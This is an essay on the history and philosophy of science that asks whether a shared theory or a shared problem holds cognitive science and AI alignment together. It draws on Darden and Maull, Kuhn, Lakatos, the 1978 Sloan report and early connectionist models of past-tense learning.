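# Shared theory or shared problem: what holds cognitive science and AI alignment together

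## What does it mean for a theory or a problem to hold a field together?

Cognitive science is the joint study of mind and intelligence by psychology, linguistics, philosophy, artificial intelligence, neuroscience and anthropology. It grew out of work in the 1950s and got its own journal, *Cognitive Science*, in 1977. Collins, introducing the journal, called it "another trapping in the formation of a new discipline" (quoted in *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*, 2006). The standard definition of the field, which Gentner (2019) cites, names its subject and adds a "central hypothesis" that thinking is best understood as computational procedures that operate on representational structures in the mind. A representation here is an internal state that stands for something and helps guide thought or action, as a remembered layout of a town guides a walk through it. Philosophers call the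 hypothesis the computational theory of mind, and it has stricter and looser versions.

AI alignment, a much younger area, is research on making AI systems act as people intend, or as is good for people. Its members dispute how much that covers. They come from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy, economics and elsewhere. Some train language models on human judgements of their answers, some try to work out what the internal parts of a trained network do, and some prove theorems about idealised agents. Alignment is usually described as a field whose members all want the same problem solved but have no theory that most of them accept. People in the field often call it "pre-paradigmatic", a word from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

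Cognitive science seems to have a theory at its centre, and AI alignment a problem. Did the computational theory really hold cognitive science together, and did the field come apart when rival theories appeared? Does alignment really have a common problem, and does it really lack a common theory? The answers could help anyone who wants researchers from different disciplines to work on one subject decide whether the group should settle on a theory early or only needs to agree on what to solve. "Hold together" and "come apart" are metaphors, though, and they need definitions before the history of either field can count as evidence.

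### The parts of a field

*Interfield Theories* (Darden and Maull, 1977) gives a useful definition of a scientific field. Darden and Maull, both philosophers of science, objected to their colleagues' habit of writing about a branch of science as though it were simply a theory. They proposed that a field consists of a central problem; a domain, meaning the items researchers take to be facts bearing on that problem; some general expectations about what a solution will look like; techniques and methods; and "sometimes, but not always", concepts, laws and theories. A field often develops a special vocabulary as well.

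Genetics is one of their examples. Its central problem is to explain the patterns in which characteristics pass from one generation to the next. Its domain consists of those characteristics and their patterns, from eye colour in fruit flies to lost enzyme activity in later molecular work. Its technique is artificial breeding. Many early geneticists, though not all, expected the answer to involve material units of heredity, and that expectation guided research before T. H. Morgan and his associates formulated the theory of the gene. By then geneticists also had their own terms, such as "locus" and "epistasis". Once Mendel's laws of inheritance were well confirmed, they became part of the domain, as further facts for a deeper theory to explain.

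On this account, a field does not need a theory. Darden and Maull allow that a field at a given moment may contain no theory, several competing theories, or one fairly successful theory. Darden (1978) restated the list a year later in *Discoveries and The Emergence of New Fields in Science*, but left out "sometimes, but not always". She may only have been abbreviating, but that qualification is what allows a field without a theory to count as a field.

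A shared problem is not enough by itself to hold a field together. For Darden and Maull, a field emerges when somebody sees a promising way to solve an important problem and starts a line of research on it. Its members are the people who use the field's techniques on that problem, not everyone who has worked on it. Applied strictly, this account would cast doubt on whether alignment is one field, since proving theorems about ideal agents and training language models have few techniques in common.

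Darden and Maull also deliberately left institutions and social ties out of their definition, because they were interested in conceptual change. That omits too much for a question about cohesion, which also involves whether people stay in a field and cite each other, so it is better to define a field as a community of researchers who share a central problem, relevant facts, methods and, sometimes, theories. A shared theory is then a substantive claim about the subject that most members accept and use to frame their work.

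Theories can also connect fields without merging them, which was the main point of the 1977 paper. Geneticists could ask where genes are located but had no technique for finding out. Cytologists, who study cells under the microscope, had one. The chromosome theory, which placed the genes in or on the chromosomes, answered the geneticists' question using the cytologists' techniques, and the two fields remained separate.

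*Where is Cognitive Science Now?* reports that many early practitioners of cognitive science hoped for a well-integrated study of the mind within one coherent theoretical framework. According to its abstract, there is little doubt that the disciplines exchange ideas, but it is much less clear that they have been integrated. A field is "multidisciplinary" if several disciplines work side by side, and "interdisciplinary" if they merge into one coherent field. People who wanted a merger could therefore consider a field a failure even if it thrives as a multidisciplinary one.

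### Objects, theories, methods, problems

Shared objects and methods can also bring disciplines together, as well as theories and problems. The philosopher Jan Schmidt uses "interdisciplinary" more broadly, for any research that crosses disciplinary boundaries. In *Philosophy and plurality*, Schmidt (2022) sorts this research into four kinds. The first forms around an object that several disciplines study, like the human brain or the hole in the ozone layer. The second forms around a theory that applies across disciplines, and his main example is systems theory. The third forms around a method, as in biomimicry, where engineers take designs from models of living things, or econophysics, which applies the techniques of physics to finance. The fourth forms around a problem, as when people from many departments work on sustainability.

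Schmidt allows that a research programme may belong to several of these kinds, although he expects one to dominate. He thinks that a person's philosophy largely determines which one looks dominant: realists start from objects, rationalists from theories, and pragmatists from problems. Cognitive science could be classified in more than one way, because its members share an object (the mind), a theory (computation over representations) and a method (computer simulation of mental processes). If they stopped accepting the theory, the object or the method might still hold the field together, but an observer choosing only between "theory" and "problem" would probably credit the problem.

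Schmidt (2011), in *What is a problem?*, complains that writers on interdisciplinarity rely on the word "problem" without defining it. Karl Popper held that all researchers study problems rather than disciplines. If so, calling research "problem-oriented" does not distinguish it from any other research. Following the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, Schmidt defines a problem by three parts: an undesired state, a desired state, and a barrier that stops people from getting from one to the other. The undesired state may lie in the future, so a danger that has not yet arrived can still be a problem, because it already calls for action.

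Alignment fits this definition closely. The undesired state is one in which AI systems act against people's intentions or interests, and the barrier is the lack of reliable ways to prevent it. Much of the worry concerns systems more capable than present ones. Cognitive science fits the definition badly, because "How does the mind work?" is an open question rather than an undesired state. Schmidt makes the same distinction. He mentions the characteristics of consciousness as a problem internal to the academy, and says that people don't mean such problems when they talk about problem-oriented research. He reserves the label for pressing issues in society at large.

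To compare the two fields, "shared problem" has to mean either a question or a practical goal that members of a field recognise as common, whatever theory they hold. Someone with a question wants an explanation and may be content with several partial ones, while someone with a practical goal wants a change in the world and has to say which change. Schmidt points out that calling a situation a problem is already a value judgement, so people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the problem.

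### Paradigms, programmes and traditions

People who judge whether a field has succeeded or failed usually use a standard from one of three philosophers of science, and some of these standards are stricter than others.

Kuhn's account is the best known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* separates two senses in which he used "paradigm". In the wide sense, it means everything a scientific community is committed to, including theories, values, instruments, techniques and even metaphysics. In the narrow sense, it means an exemplar, a past solution so impressive that others model their work on it, as chemists did with Lavoisier's use of the balance. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and how to approach them, and sets the standard for a good answer. In the pre-paradigm period, before a science has an exemplar, rival schools argue over fundamentals and make little collective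 progress. But these schools have problems in common, and the period ends when one school solves some of them so well that members of the others join it. So for Kuhn, having a shared problem but no shared theory is a normal early stage of a science.

Kuhn was less encouraging about problems from outside science. In a passage that Schmidt quotes, he observed that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, that its members cannot restate as puzzles. A field that exists to solve a practical problem might therefore stop working on part of that problem once it gains a paradigm.

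Imre Lakatos studied science in terms of research programmes, each a series of theories with the same "hard core". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, researchers choose to protect the core. When a prediction fails, they change the surrounding "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions instead. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation formed such a core. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way that did not fit these laws, but they kept the laws until Einstein's theory came along. Lakatos thought they were right to. Whether protecting a core is reasonable or merely stubborn depends on the programme's record over time. A programme is progressive if its successive theories predict surprising new facts and some of the predictions come true. It degenerates if its theories stop making such predictions or the predictions keep failing.

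Larry Laudan's research tradition is looser than Lakatos's research programme. *The Methodology of "Research Traditions" in Larry Laudan* describes it as a number of specific theories together with many metaphysical and conceptual assumptions that its scientists share. Laudan saw science as solving problems more than seeking truth, and judged a tradition by how well it solved them. He also allowed a tradition's basic assumptions to change gradually, whereas for Lakatos a change in the core makes a new programme.

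The verdict can depend on which of these standards is used. Suppose a psychologist keeps the idea that thinking is computation but gives up the idea that it works on sentence-like symbols. By Lakatos's standard, this is a new programme if the symbols belonged to the core, and a repaired one if they belonged to the belt. By Laudan's, it may be one tradition developing. There has already been a similar dispute about cognitive science as a whole. Núñez and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, concluded that the cohesive science its founders had in view, "explicitly named in the singular", had not materialised. They also found no successful research programme in Lakatos's sense. Cooper (2019), in *Multidisciplinary flux and multiple research traditions within Cognitive Science*, replied that many early researchers never intended a merged field, and that Lakatos's criterion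 is the wrong one for a whole discipline. Cooper is more convincing on the second point, at least if Darden and Maull are right that theories within one field can compete, since a field may well then contain several programmes without being one itself.

### Three things called fragmentation

People who say that a field has fragmented may mean any of three things.

A field can divide over theory, when its members no longer accept the same basic account of the subject. This kind of division is the hardest to measure. A survey could ask researchers which claims they accept, or readers could code a sample of papers by the framework each one uses, but both methods require somebody to decide first which differences are basic. Counts of authors and citations are not enough to measure it, because people often cite work they are attacking.

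Another is separation, in which the field divides into groups that do not collaborate. Counting works well here because co-authorship shows who works with whom, and citations show whose work researchers acknowledge. *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science* traces which journals cite *Cognitive Science* and which ones it cites. If a field had separated, its members would form clusters with many links inside them and few between them.

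The last is loss of balance, where one discipline crowds out the rest. Schunn, Crowley and Okada (1998) measured it for the journal and annual meeting of the Cognitive Science Society by looking at authors' departments, training, research methods and citations. Cognitive psychology and computer science dominated, but a growing share of the work, roughly 30–50% in recent years, combined more than one discipline. So the dominance of a few disciplines doesn't show that a field's disciplines work separately.

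A field can also become imbalanced without any dispute over theory. *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level* (2012) suggests that when a mixed field surrounded by larger ones draws more heavily on one of them than on the others, a gradual takeover by that discipline may be "a nearly inevitable consequence" of the surroundings. Psychology has always been the largest presence in cognitive science. If the takeover argument is sound, psychologists might have come to dominate the field even if they had all continued to believe that thinking is computation. Anyone who blames theoretical disputes for the field's present shape has to rule out this explanation.

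### When the problem contains a theory

Theory and problem are often separate parts of a field, as they have appeared so far. But a problem has to be put into words, and the wording can presuppose a theory.

Some research questions presuppose a theory. Anyone can ask how people recognise a face they have seen once before, whatever they believe about minds. But only people who already think that the brain stores representations and computes with them can ask what computations it performs on its stored representations of faces. A researcher who denies this would reject the question rather than answer it differently. In alignment, asking how to make AI systems do what people intend assumes fairly little. Asking how to write down an objective that an AI system can safely maximise assumes that such a system maximises some objective, which is a theory about what advanced AI will be like.

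The genetics case shows how this can happen. Early geneticists expected to find material units of heredity before they had a theory of the gene, and that expectation was already partly theoretical. Mendel's laws, at first treated as findings, then became things to explain. Something similar may happen to any successful theory. After a generation, people who learned the field through it may no longer notice that it is a claim, and may assume it in the questions they ask. As Kuhn put it in a line Schmidt quotes, a paradigm "determines the choice of problems".

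This blurs the contrast between the two kinds of field but does not remove it. A rough test is whether someone who rejects the theory can still state the problem and recognise a solution to it. If so, the problem is shared independently of the theory. If only people who accept the theory can make sense of the problem, the field has a common theory, even though it looks as though it has a common problem.

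### What each view predicts

According to an introductory history of cognitive science on the website Brewminate, the new discipline could be highly unified in the 1950s because the digital computer offered the only plausible idea of information processing. Rival ideas have since appeared, and the discipline may be fragmenting. This is a plain statement of the theory-first view, and it can be tested. If a theory holds a field together, the field should loosen after a substantial number of its members come to dispute the theory. People on opposite sides of the dispute should stop working together, while people on the same side carry on. Disagreement alone cannot count as loosening, or the prediction would be true by definition. There must be evidence that members have separated or that whole disciplines have left.

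If a problem holds a field together, quarrels over theory should do much less damage, because both sides still want to explain the same thing or avert the same danger and so have a reason to keep reading each other's work. Such a field should split when its members redefine the problem. If the problem is practical, they may come to disagree about any of Dörner's three parts: what is wrong now or soon, what they want instead, or what stands in the way. Researchers who no longer agree on what counts as success have less reason to follow each other's work, even when they use the same methods and hold the same theory.

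A field's survival alone is weak evidence that either a shared theory or a shared problem holds it together. Journals, societies and university posts can keep a field going for years after its members have stopped needing one another, and so can a shared object or method. Better evidence comes from times when members stopped sharing a theory but still shared a problem, or the reverse. Cognitive scientists have disputed their theory several times while still asking how the mind works, and AI alignment has grown quickly while its members argued over what "aligned" means.

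## Did cognitive science begin with a shared theory of mind?

Early cognitive scientists did not all accept the same version of the computational theory of mind, although philosophers usually assume that they shared the theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, people generally assume that it is the field's "main working hypothesis". Whether they shared it matters because disputes over a theory can break up a field only if its members shared the theory in the first place.

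### The symposium of 1956

In *The cognitive revolution*, the psychologist George Miller (2003) dates the conception of cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon opened the morning with a paper on their "logic machine", a computer program that found proofs for theorems in logic. The linguist Noam Chomsky presented a grammar as a set of rules that generate the sentences of a language. Miller talked about the limits of short-term memory. He left with a conviction, "more intuitive than rational", that experimental psychology, linguistics and the computer simulation of thought were parts of something larger.

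Newell and Simon's paper, like Chomsky's, explained an ability by rules that operate on symbols. In logic, for example, a rule allows anyone who has "p" to write "q or p", whatever the letters stand for. One of Chomsky's rules replaces the symbol for a sentence with the symbols for a noun phrase and a verb phrase. For Miller, rules like these offered a way out of behaviourism, the school that had confined American experimental psychology to the observable behaviour of people and animals. A rule of grammar is a hypothesis about the unseen mental processes behind what people say.

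Other speakers that day relied less on symbols and rules. Nathaniel Rochester and his colleagues at IBM had used the largest computer then available to test Donald Hebb's theory of how groups of brain cells come to act together. John Swets and Theodore Birdsall explained how signal-detection theory, a statistical account of how observers tell signals from noise, could contribute to the study of perception. So even on the field's supposed birthday, the speakers shared an interest in what goes on inside the head more than they shared a theory of it. Miller remembered expecting the disciplines to work out "their shared concerns" together, a hope that was at least as much about shared problems as about a shared theory.

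### Three versions of the theory

Newell and Simon later stated the boldest version of the computational theory. A physical symbol system is a physical machine, such as a computer, that stores symbols and changes them according to rules. They hypothesized that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for thinking, which means that anything that thinks, human or not, must be one, and that a computer with the right program can think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces part of the theory's appeal to Alan Turing's universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine, given a description of it on its tape. Many theorists supposed that general intelligence was this kind of flexibility, because minds and programmable computers both have to handle problems that nobody could list in advance.

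Classical computationalism is a claim about how the human mind works, and it leaves open whether other kinds of minds work the same way. Jerry Fodor defended it from 1975, and Zenon Pylyshyn joined him in a well-known 1988 paper. Fodor held that people think in an inner "language of thought" and that thinking consists of operations on its sentences. These operations depend only on a sentence's form, as a computer's operations depend only on the form of its code. This offered a possible solution to the old puzzle of how a thought's meaning can affect what a body does. If the rules keep form consistent with meaning, a machine that responds only to form will still behave as though meaning mattered.

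Fodor's version is weaker than Newell and Simon's because it covers fewer thinkers, but it is more demanding in one respect. Fodor's representations must be built from parts, as sentences are built from words, whereas Newell's symbols only have to point, roughly speaking, to the values of variables. Writers on both sides use "symbol" without saying which they mean, and this has caused much confusion.

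In the third version, the theory is only that the mind represents things and computes, in some sense of "compute". In the loosest sense, any information processing counts as computation, even if it uses smoothly varying quantities instead of separate symbols. Paul Thagard's definition of cognitive science, which includes a "central hypothesis" about representations and procedures, fits this version. Some philosophers loosen the theory further and hold that the mind computes whether or not it manipulates representations.

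Even Newell, Simon and Fodor, who proposed strict versions of the computational theory, limited what it covered. In 1972 Newell and Simon did not try to explain perception or movement in computational terms. Fodor set almost the opposite limit. By 2001 he was arguing that computation explained perception and other specialised processes but could not explain general reasoning.

A small example shows how much the strict versions assert. Newell and Simon wrote programs out of production rules, which have the form "if this condition holds, do that". Suppose a child works out 3 + 2 by starting at 3 and counting on two more. A model of the child could have a working memory, which at first contains only the goal "add 3 and 2", a stored list of which number comes after which, and three rules:

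1. If the goal is to add A and B, and there is no running total, set the total to A and the count to 0.
2. If the goal is to add A and B, and there is a count that differs from B, move both the total and the count on to the next number.
3. If the goal is to add A and B, and the count equals B, announce the total and delete the goal.

Rule 1 first sets the total to 3 and the count to 0. Rule 2 then applies twice, raising them to 4 and 1, then to 5 and 2. The count now equals B, so rule 3 applies and the model outputs 5.

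A pocket calculator also gets 5, but by different steps. A classical computationalist who accepts this model claims that the child has internal states corresponding to "total", "count" and the numerals, and goes through the model's steps in order. If so, the child should take longer to add 3 + 5 than 3 + 2, because rule 2 has to apply three more times, and an experimenter could measure the difference. The letters A and B are placeholders, so a child who can add 3 and 2 in this way can also add 2 and 3, and any other pair the stored list covers. Fodor argued similarly that only a system that recombines parts by rule could explain how people can produce indefinitely many sentences. The rules respond only to the shapes of the symbols, so the model would go through exactly the same steps if every numeral, including those in the stored list, became an arbitrary squiggle.

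Someone who holds only the broad version can reject the classical account of the child. They need only say that something in the child stands for the two quantities and that some process turns them into an answer. The child might have no stored rules and no single state that means "3". A believer in the physical symbol system hypothesis would accept the classical account and add that any creature or machine that thinks must work on symbols by rules of some kind.

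### Why "science" and not "sciences"?

In 1973 Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in the Theoretical Psychology Unit at Edinburgh, defended the singular in "cognitive science". He was replying to a sceptical survey of artificial intelligence research by the mathematician James Lighthill, which Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned and published together with several replies. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) credits Longuet-Higgins with coining the term in his reply. Abrahamsen and Bechtel, in *History and core themes*, date its first appearance in print to two books of 1975, but the reply is two years older.

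In Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence: a paper symposium* (1973), Longuet-Higgins agreed with most of Lighthill's criticisms and said he thought the main justification for artificial intelligence was the light it could throw on human thought. He grouped the "cognitive sciences" that would benefit under four headings: mathematical, linguistic, psychological and physiological. He then suggested that "perhaps" the singular would be better, because in the end nobody could study any of these subjects in isolation. His argument relies on the subjects' dependence on each other, so it would hold even if their practitioners disagreed about what thinking is.

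Longuet-Higgins believed that the cognitive sciences should share a medium. He wrote that computer programs were the only medium available for stating sufficiently sophisticated theories of cognition, and that a program's defects would show as soon as somebody ran it. But people can share this method without sharing a theory. Meteorologists use programs to simulate storms without thinking that storms compute. Manera and Tirassa (2010) list two separate steps in the founding of cognitive science: several disciplines adopted computer simulation as a unifying method, and some researchers claimed that minds really are digital computers. Longuet-Higgins's position was somewhere between the two. He wanted to study the "software" of the brain, and he described a central problem of psychology as how our knowledge "is represented and deployed". Accepting that description means accepting that the mind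 contains representations.

### The Sloan report

A 1978 report to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, defined the problem to include computation as well. The Foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience, and two of its vice-presidents wanted the next one to bridge the gap between brain and mind. In 1977 Miller heard that the Foundation might put the money into artificial intelligence. He argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would then be spent on computers, and that artificial intelligence was only one part of a movement involving at least six disciplines. It helped that the Foundation was sensitive to the accusation that it had become part of MIT's endowment.

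The Foundation set up a committee from the different fields, which met once, in Kansas City. Its members soon found that each knew one discipline well and had heard of two or three interesting results in the others. After some hours they were unwilling to judge one another's subjects. Each member wrote a summary of their own field, and three editors, Samuel Jay Keyser, Edward Walker and Miller, "patched together" the report.

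Gentner's *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic* (2019) quotes the editors' best-known sentence, in which they wrote that "a common research objective" had brought cognitive science into existence. That objective was "to discover the representational and computational capacities of the mind" and how these are realised in the brain.

The sentence states a problem that presupposes a theory, because nobody can set out to discover the mind's representational and computational capacities without believing that it has some. The editors could have stated a problem without the theory by writing that the field wanted to explain how people perceive, remember, reason and use language. A strict behaviourist would have disliked that vocabulary but could have recognised the abilities. The editors instead treated the computational theory as settled, something to fill in rather than test.

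However, the theory they assumed was minimal. Their objective doesn't mention rules, symbols, a language of thought or digital computers. Even the word "capacities" commits them to little. Anyone who can do sums in their head has a capacity to compute, but recognising a friend or catching a ball may not be computation. The last part of the sentence also includes neuroscience in the objective, although classical computationalism doesn't specify how the brain realises its symbols. So of the three versions, the editors committed themselves to the broad one at most.

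The report's only figure showed even less unity, because it connected the six disciplines only in pairs. It placed them at the corners of a hexagon and drew eleven of the fifteen possible lines between them. Each line stood for existing work that used the tools of two disciplines, such as computational linguistics, which joined linguistics to computer science.

*Stabilizing cognition*, a study of the Sloan report in the journal *Theory & Psychology*, treats this looseness as central. It describes the modern concept of cognition as a "factish", sociologist Bruno Latour's blend of "fact" and "fetish" for things that people construct but that still have real effects. On this reading, the report could not have succeeded without giving "cognition" an institutional home while leaving different disciplines free to use the term differently. Miller's account of the Kansas City meeting supports this,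 since committee members who would not judge each other's fields were in no position to impose one meaning on them. The study also concludes that a final consensus about cognition is neither possible nor desirable, but a 1978 funding report is not enough evidence to settle that much larger claim.

### Was there a shared core?

A report to a funder shows what its editors thought was worth saying, and other researchers may have seen the field differently. The philosopher Von Eckardt (1993) made the most careful case for a shared core in *What is cognitive science?*. After examining Kuhn's paradigms and Laudan's research traditions, she proposed describing a young science by the framework of commitments its practitioners share. Robinson's (1994) review of the book, also titled *What is Cognitive Science?*, lists four kinds of commitment: the domain the science studies, its basic questions, its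 substantive assumptions and its methodological assumptions. Most of the commitments are descriptive, meaning that all or almost all practitioners accept them. Von Eckardt defended some of the others as necessary for cognitive scientists' practice to make sense.

The domain of cognitive science was the cognition of normal adults, and its basic questions were about what exactly a particular human capacity is, such as the capacity to read or to recognise faces. Its substantive assumptions were that the mind is a system that represents and that it is a computer of some kind, whether conventional, connectionist (a network of simple units) or a combination of the two.

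This framework separates cognitive science's basic questions from the assumptions about how to answer them, which the Sloan editors did not distinguish. Computation and representation appear only in Von Eckardt's assumptions, so people who gave up those assumptions could go on asking the questions. According to Robinson, Von Eckardt also put a question mark beside a few of the commitments, including the requirement, which Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted on, that representations have constituent structure, meaning parts that combine as words do in a sentence. Von Eckardt, the most careful advocate of a common core, was therefore not sure that classical computationalism belonged in it.

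Thagard's textbook *Mind* (1996) has a similar core, which he called the "computational-representational understanding of the mind". Garfield reviewed it together with Von Eckardt's book in *Just What Is Cognitive Science Anyway?* (1999) and thought that both mistook part of the field for the whole. He said they left out most of linguistics and neuroscience, along with the study of children, brain damage and animals. He also argued that Von Eckardt's computational assumption allowed so many kinds of computer that it risked being empty, and that any science that uses mathematics could adopt a similar assumption. He concluded that the projects of cognitive science share only a family resemblance.

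Garfield, who mentions that he co-wrote a competing textbook, is persuasive about the omissions but less so when he calls the assumption empty. The assumption had opponents from the start, which an empty one would not have. They included the behaviourists and the psychologist James Gibson, who thought that people pick up information directly from the light around them without processing it in steps. Garfield also concedes that many cognitive scientists would endorse the assumption as Von Eckardt words it, so his disagreement with her on this point is over whether "almost all" of them accept it or only "many".

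*History of Cognitive Science* (2015) describes a much narrower core. It calls the field a loose coalition of disciplines around a "core program", whose basic question, taken from Plato by way of Chomsky, is how people can know so much from such brief and limited contact with the world. The programme's answer is that much of this knowledge is innate in form, and that the mind extracts the rest from the senses by rule-governed operations on symbols. The essay places challengers such as Gibson in an "outer paradigm" around the core. The core is therefore certain to look united, because anyone who rejects it is counted as outside it. Its main authorities are Chomsky, Fodor, Pylyshyn, Newell and the vision scientist David Marr, a small and rather like-minded part of the early field.

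The strict version nevertheless looked like everybody's theory because researchers shared a model, the digital computer. LibreTexts' *Cognitive Science or the Cognitive Sciences?* points out that computers gave them a single notion of information processing, the manipulation of symbols by rules. Researchers assumed the brain was digital too, since a nerve cell either fires or does not.

But psychologists were disputing the strict version well before the Sloan report. In one series of experiments, Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked people to rotate geometric figures in their minds. Abrahamsen and Bechtel report that the time people took rose linearly with the angle of rotation, as though they were turning a real object. Shepard and Cooper concluded that the mental operation was analog, meaning it passed smoothly through the positions in between. Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn argued that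 some representations are images, not strings of symbols, and a long debate followed. The two sides disagreed about the strict theory but shared the broad one, since both were asking what the mind's representations are like and what operations it performs on them.

Those who did accept symbols and rules also disagreed about which ones. In 1972 Terry Winograd wrote a famous program that followed English commands about a simulated world of blocks, and he found Chomsky's grammar unsuitable for it. Roger Schank, who later helped found the Cognitive Science Society, rejected Chomsky's separation of grammar from meaning in the programs he built. Chomsky took little from cognitive scientists, and the linguists who most influenced the computer modellers had rebelled against him.

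Looking across the field's whole history, Abrahamsen and Bechtel find "few if any core characteristics embraced by all cognitive scientists" beyond an interest in cognition and a habit of crossing disciplines. But they describe computational models built from symbols as the "high-energy core" of the field when it got its name in the late 1970s, when few people were at its centre. Of the fifteen articles in the first volume of *Cognitive Science*, in 1977, eight came from computer scientists, six from psychologists and one from authors in both disciplines. Most were about computational models. The opening issues, as listed in dblp's *Cognitive Science, Volume 1, 1977* (1977), include "Human and Computational Question Answering" and an overview of a language for representing knowledge in a computer. The contributors plainly shared a way of working, and most of them probably shared the broad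 theory too. It is harder to say the same of the anthropologists, neuroscientists and philosophers in the Sloan hexagon, who had no articles in the volume. If the field began with a common theory, it was the broad version, and its most committed supporters were in two of the six disciplines, computer science and psychology.

### What the founders remembered

In August 2019 Gentner asked Donald Norman and Allan Collins, two of the people who had started the journal and the Cognitive Science Society, whether they had meant the field to have a cohesive subject matter and integrated theories. Norman replied that he "most definitely did NOT believe" there would ever be a single coherent view of cognition. He wrote that no discipline has one and that he could not imagine a perspective that would unite the study of neurons with the study of metaphor. Collins said he had not thought about the matter,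 and doubted that Norman or Schank had. They had noticed that artificial intelligence, psychology and computational linguistics "were addressing related issues", and thought a journal about the theoretical interactions between them would be useful.

There are reasons to be careful with these answers. The two men gave them some forty years after the events. Gentner had sent both the article in which Núñez and colleagues judged the field a failure by this standard, so each knew that a "yes" would support that judgment. And neither could speak for Newell, Simon or Miller, who had all died by then.

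Documents from the time support their main point, though. The journal's first subtitle was "A multidisciplinary journal of artificial intelligence, psychology, and language", which matches Collins's three disciplines almost exactly. In 1975 Norman and his colleagues at San Diego had written only that people from linguistics, artificial intelligence and psychology "may be creating a new field". Neither text promises that these disciplines will merge or that one theory will cover them all.

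Norman, however, denied only that one theory could span every level from the neuron to culture. Someone can deny that and still hold the broad theory that the mind represents and computes, just as biologists can accept evolution without expecting one theory to explain both digestion and birdsong. In the early 1970s Norman was building a computer model of how people store the meanings of words. Collins's three disciplines all worked with computational models, which is surely part of why he saw their issues as related. Gentner, who argues that cognitive science never had a single cohesive theory and never should, writes in the same article that it "retains its core commitment to the importance of representation and processing". The testimony is good evidence that these founders did not plan a merger, but little evidence either way about whether they held the broad theory.

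Miller remembered a larger ambition, which in 2003 he called "the original dream of a unified science". He described it in nearly the same words that he and his fellow editors had used for the field's common objective in 1978. This too is a recollection, written twenty-five years after the report, but the close match in wording suggests that for Miller the 1978 sentence had expressed a hope of unification from the beginning. By 2003 he preferred to speak of "the cognitive sciences, in the plural", and he noted that some veterans of the Sloan programme doubted whether there was anything to call cognitive science, but he wrote that the dream "still has an appeal that I cannot resist".

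## Did connectionism break the shared theory or widen it?

Connectionism models thought with networks of simple units that learn by changing the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers had experimented with such networks since the 1950s, but the networks became a serious alternative to symbols and rules only in the 1980s. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), two volumes by the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland and a group of colleagues, did the most to establish them. Two years later, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn noted with some irritation that people were calling the new approach a Kuhnian "paradigm shift". If it was one, cognitive science lost its shared theory about a decade after getting its own journal. But most of the field had probably shared only the broad theory that the mind represents things and computes,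 and it isn't obvious that connectionists disagreed with that.

### How a network computes and learns

In the simplest networks a unit is either on or off. The modeller turns on a pattern of input units, which stands for a stimulus, and the network responds with a pattern of output units. Every connection has a weight, which is a positive or negative number. An output unit adds up the weights on its connections from the input units that are on, and the further this total exceeds the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit is to come on. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, a chapter of the second volume, used this formula for the probability:

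1 / (1 + e^(−(total − threshold)/T))

The number T sets how random the units are. When T is small, a unit almost always turns on when its input is above its threshold and stays off when its input is below it.

Suppose an output unit has connections from four input units, with weights of 2, −3, 0 and 5, and a threshold of 1. A stimulus turns on the first three inputs. The total is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, which is 2 below the threshold. If T is 2, the unit has a 27% chance of coming on. Suppose it stays off when it should have come on. The learning rule then adds 1 to the weight from each active input and subtracts 1 from the threshold. The weights are now 3, −2, 1 and 5 (the last is unchanged because its input was off), and the threshold is 0. When the same stimulus appears again, the total is 2 and the unit has a 73% chance of being right. If the unit had come on when it should have stayed off, the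 rule would have subtracted 1 from the weight from each active input and added 1 to the threshold. If the unit had been right, nothing would have changed.

Rumelhart and McClelland used a toy network with eight input and eight output units to show how this procedure can imitate a rule that has exceptions. Each input pattern turned on one of units 1 to 3, one of units 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule was to keep the first two and swap 7 with 8, so that 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception was 1-4-7, which had to stay the same.

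They first trained the network on the exception and a single regular pattern, twenty times each, until each output unit was right about 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all eighteen patterns. After ten rounds the network was swapping 7 and 8 in the exception too, which it had mostly got right before. After 500 rounds it was right nearly every time on all eighteen. The patterns all use the same connections, so training on seventeen regular patterns could override what the network had learned about the one exception. This stopped once the network made so few mistakes on the regular patterns that they no longer changed the weights much.

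### Learning the past tense

Children learning English go through something similar. At first they use a few past tenses, such as "came" and "went", and get them right. Later they say "comed" and "goed", and over several years they return to the correct forms. In the middle period they can also produce past tenses for invented verbs. When told that somebody "ricks", they often say he "ricked" yesterday. Psychologists had taken this as fairly strong evidence that children discover a rule, "add *-ed*", and apply it too widely.

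Rumelhart and McClelland built a larger network to show that no such rule was needed. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's root and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense. Each unit stood for features of three neighbouring sounds. The word "came", for example, has a consonant made at the back of the mouth, then a vowel, then a consonant made at the front. All the connections started at zero.

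They used 506 verbs. For the first ten rounds, they trained the network on only the ten most frequent, eight of which were irregular. They then added 410 less frequent verbs, 334 of them regular, and trained it for another 190 rounds. They held back the remaining 86 for testing.

The network did well on the common irregular verbs for ten rounds. When the new verbs arrived, its performance on these irregulars dropped, and for about twenty rounds forms like "gived" were stronger than the correct ones, before it slowly recovered. Like preschool children, it made the most *-ed* errors on irregular verbs like "blow" and "see" and the fewest on verbs like "feel" and "catch", and the order of difficulty was roughly the same. The researchers who had collected the children's data thought that "felt" was easy because children can tell from its final *t* that it is a past tense. But Rumelhart and McClelland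 always gave the network each root paired with its past tense, so it never had to work out which words were past tenses. They suggested that "felt" is easy because it ends like a regular past tense.

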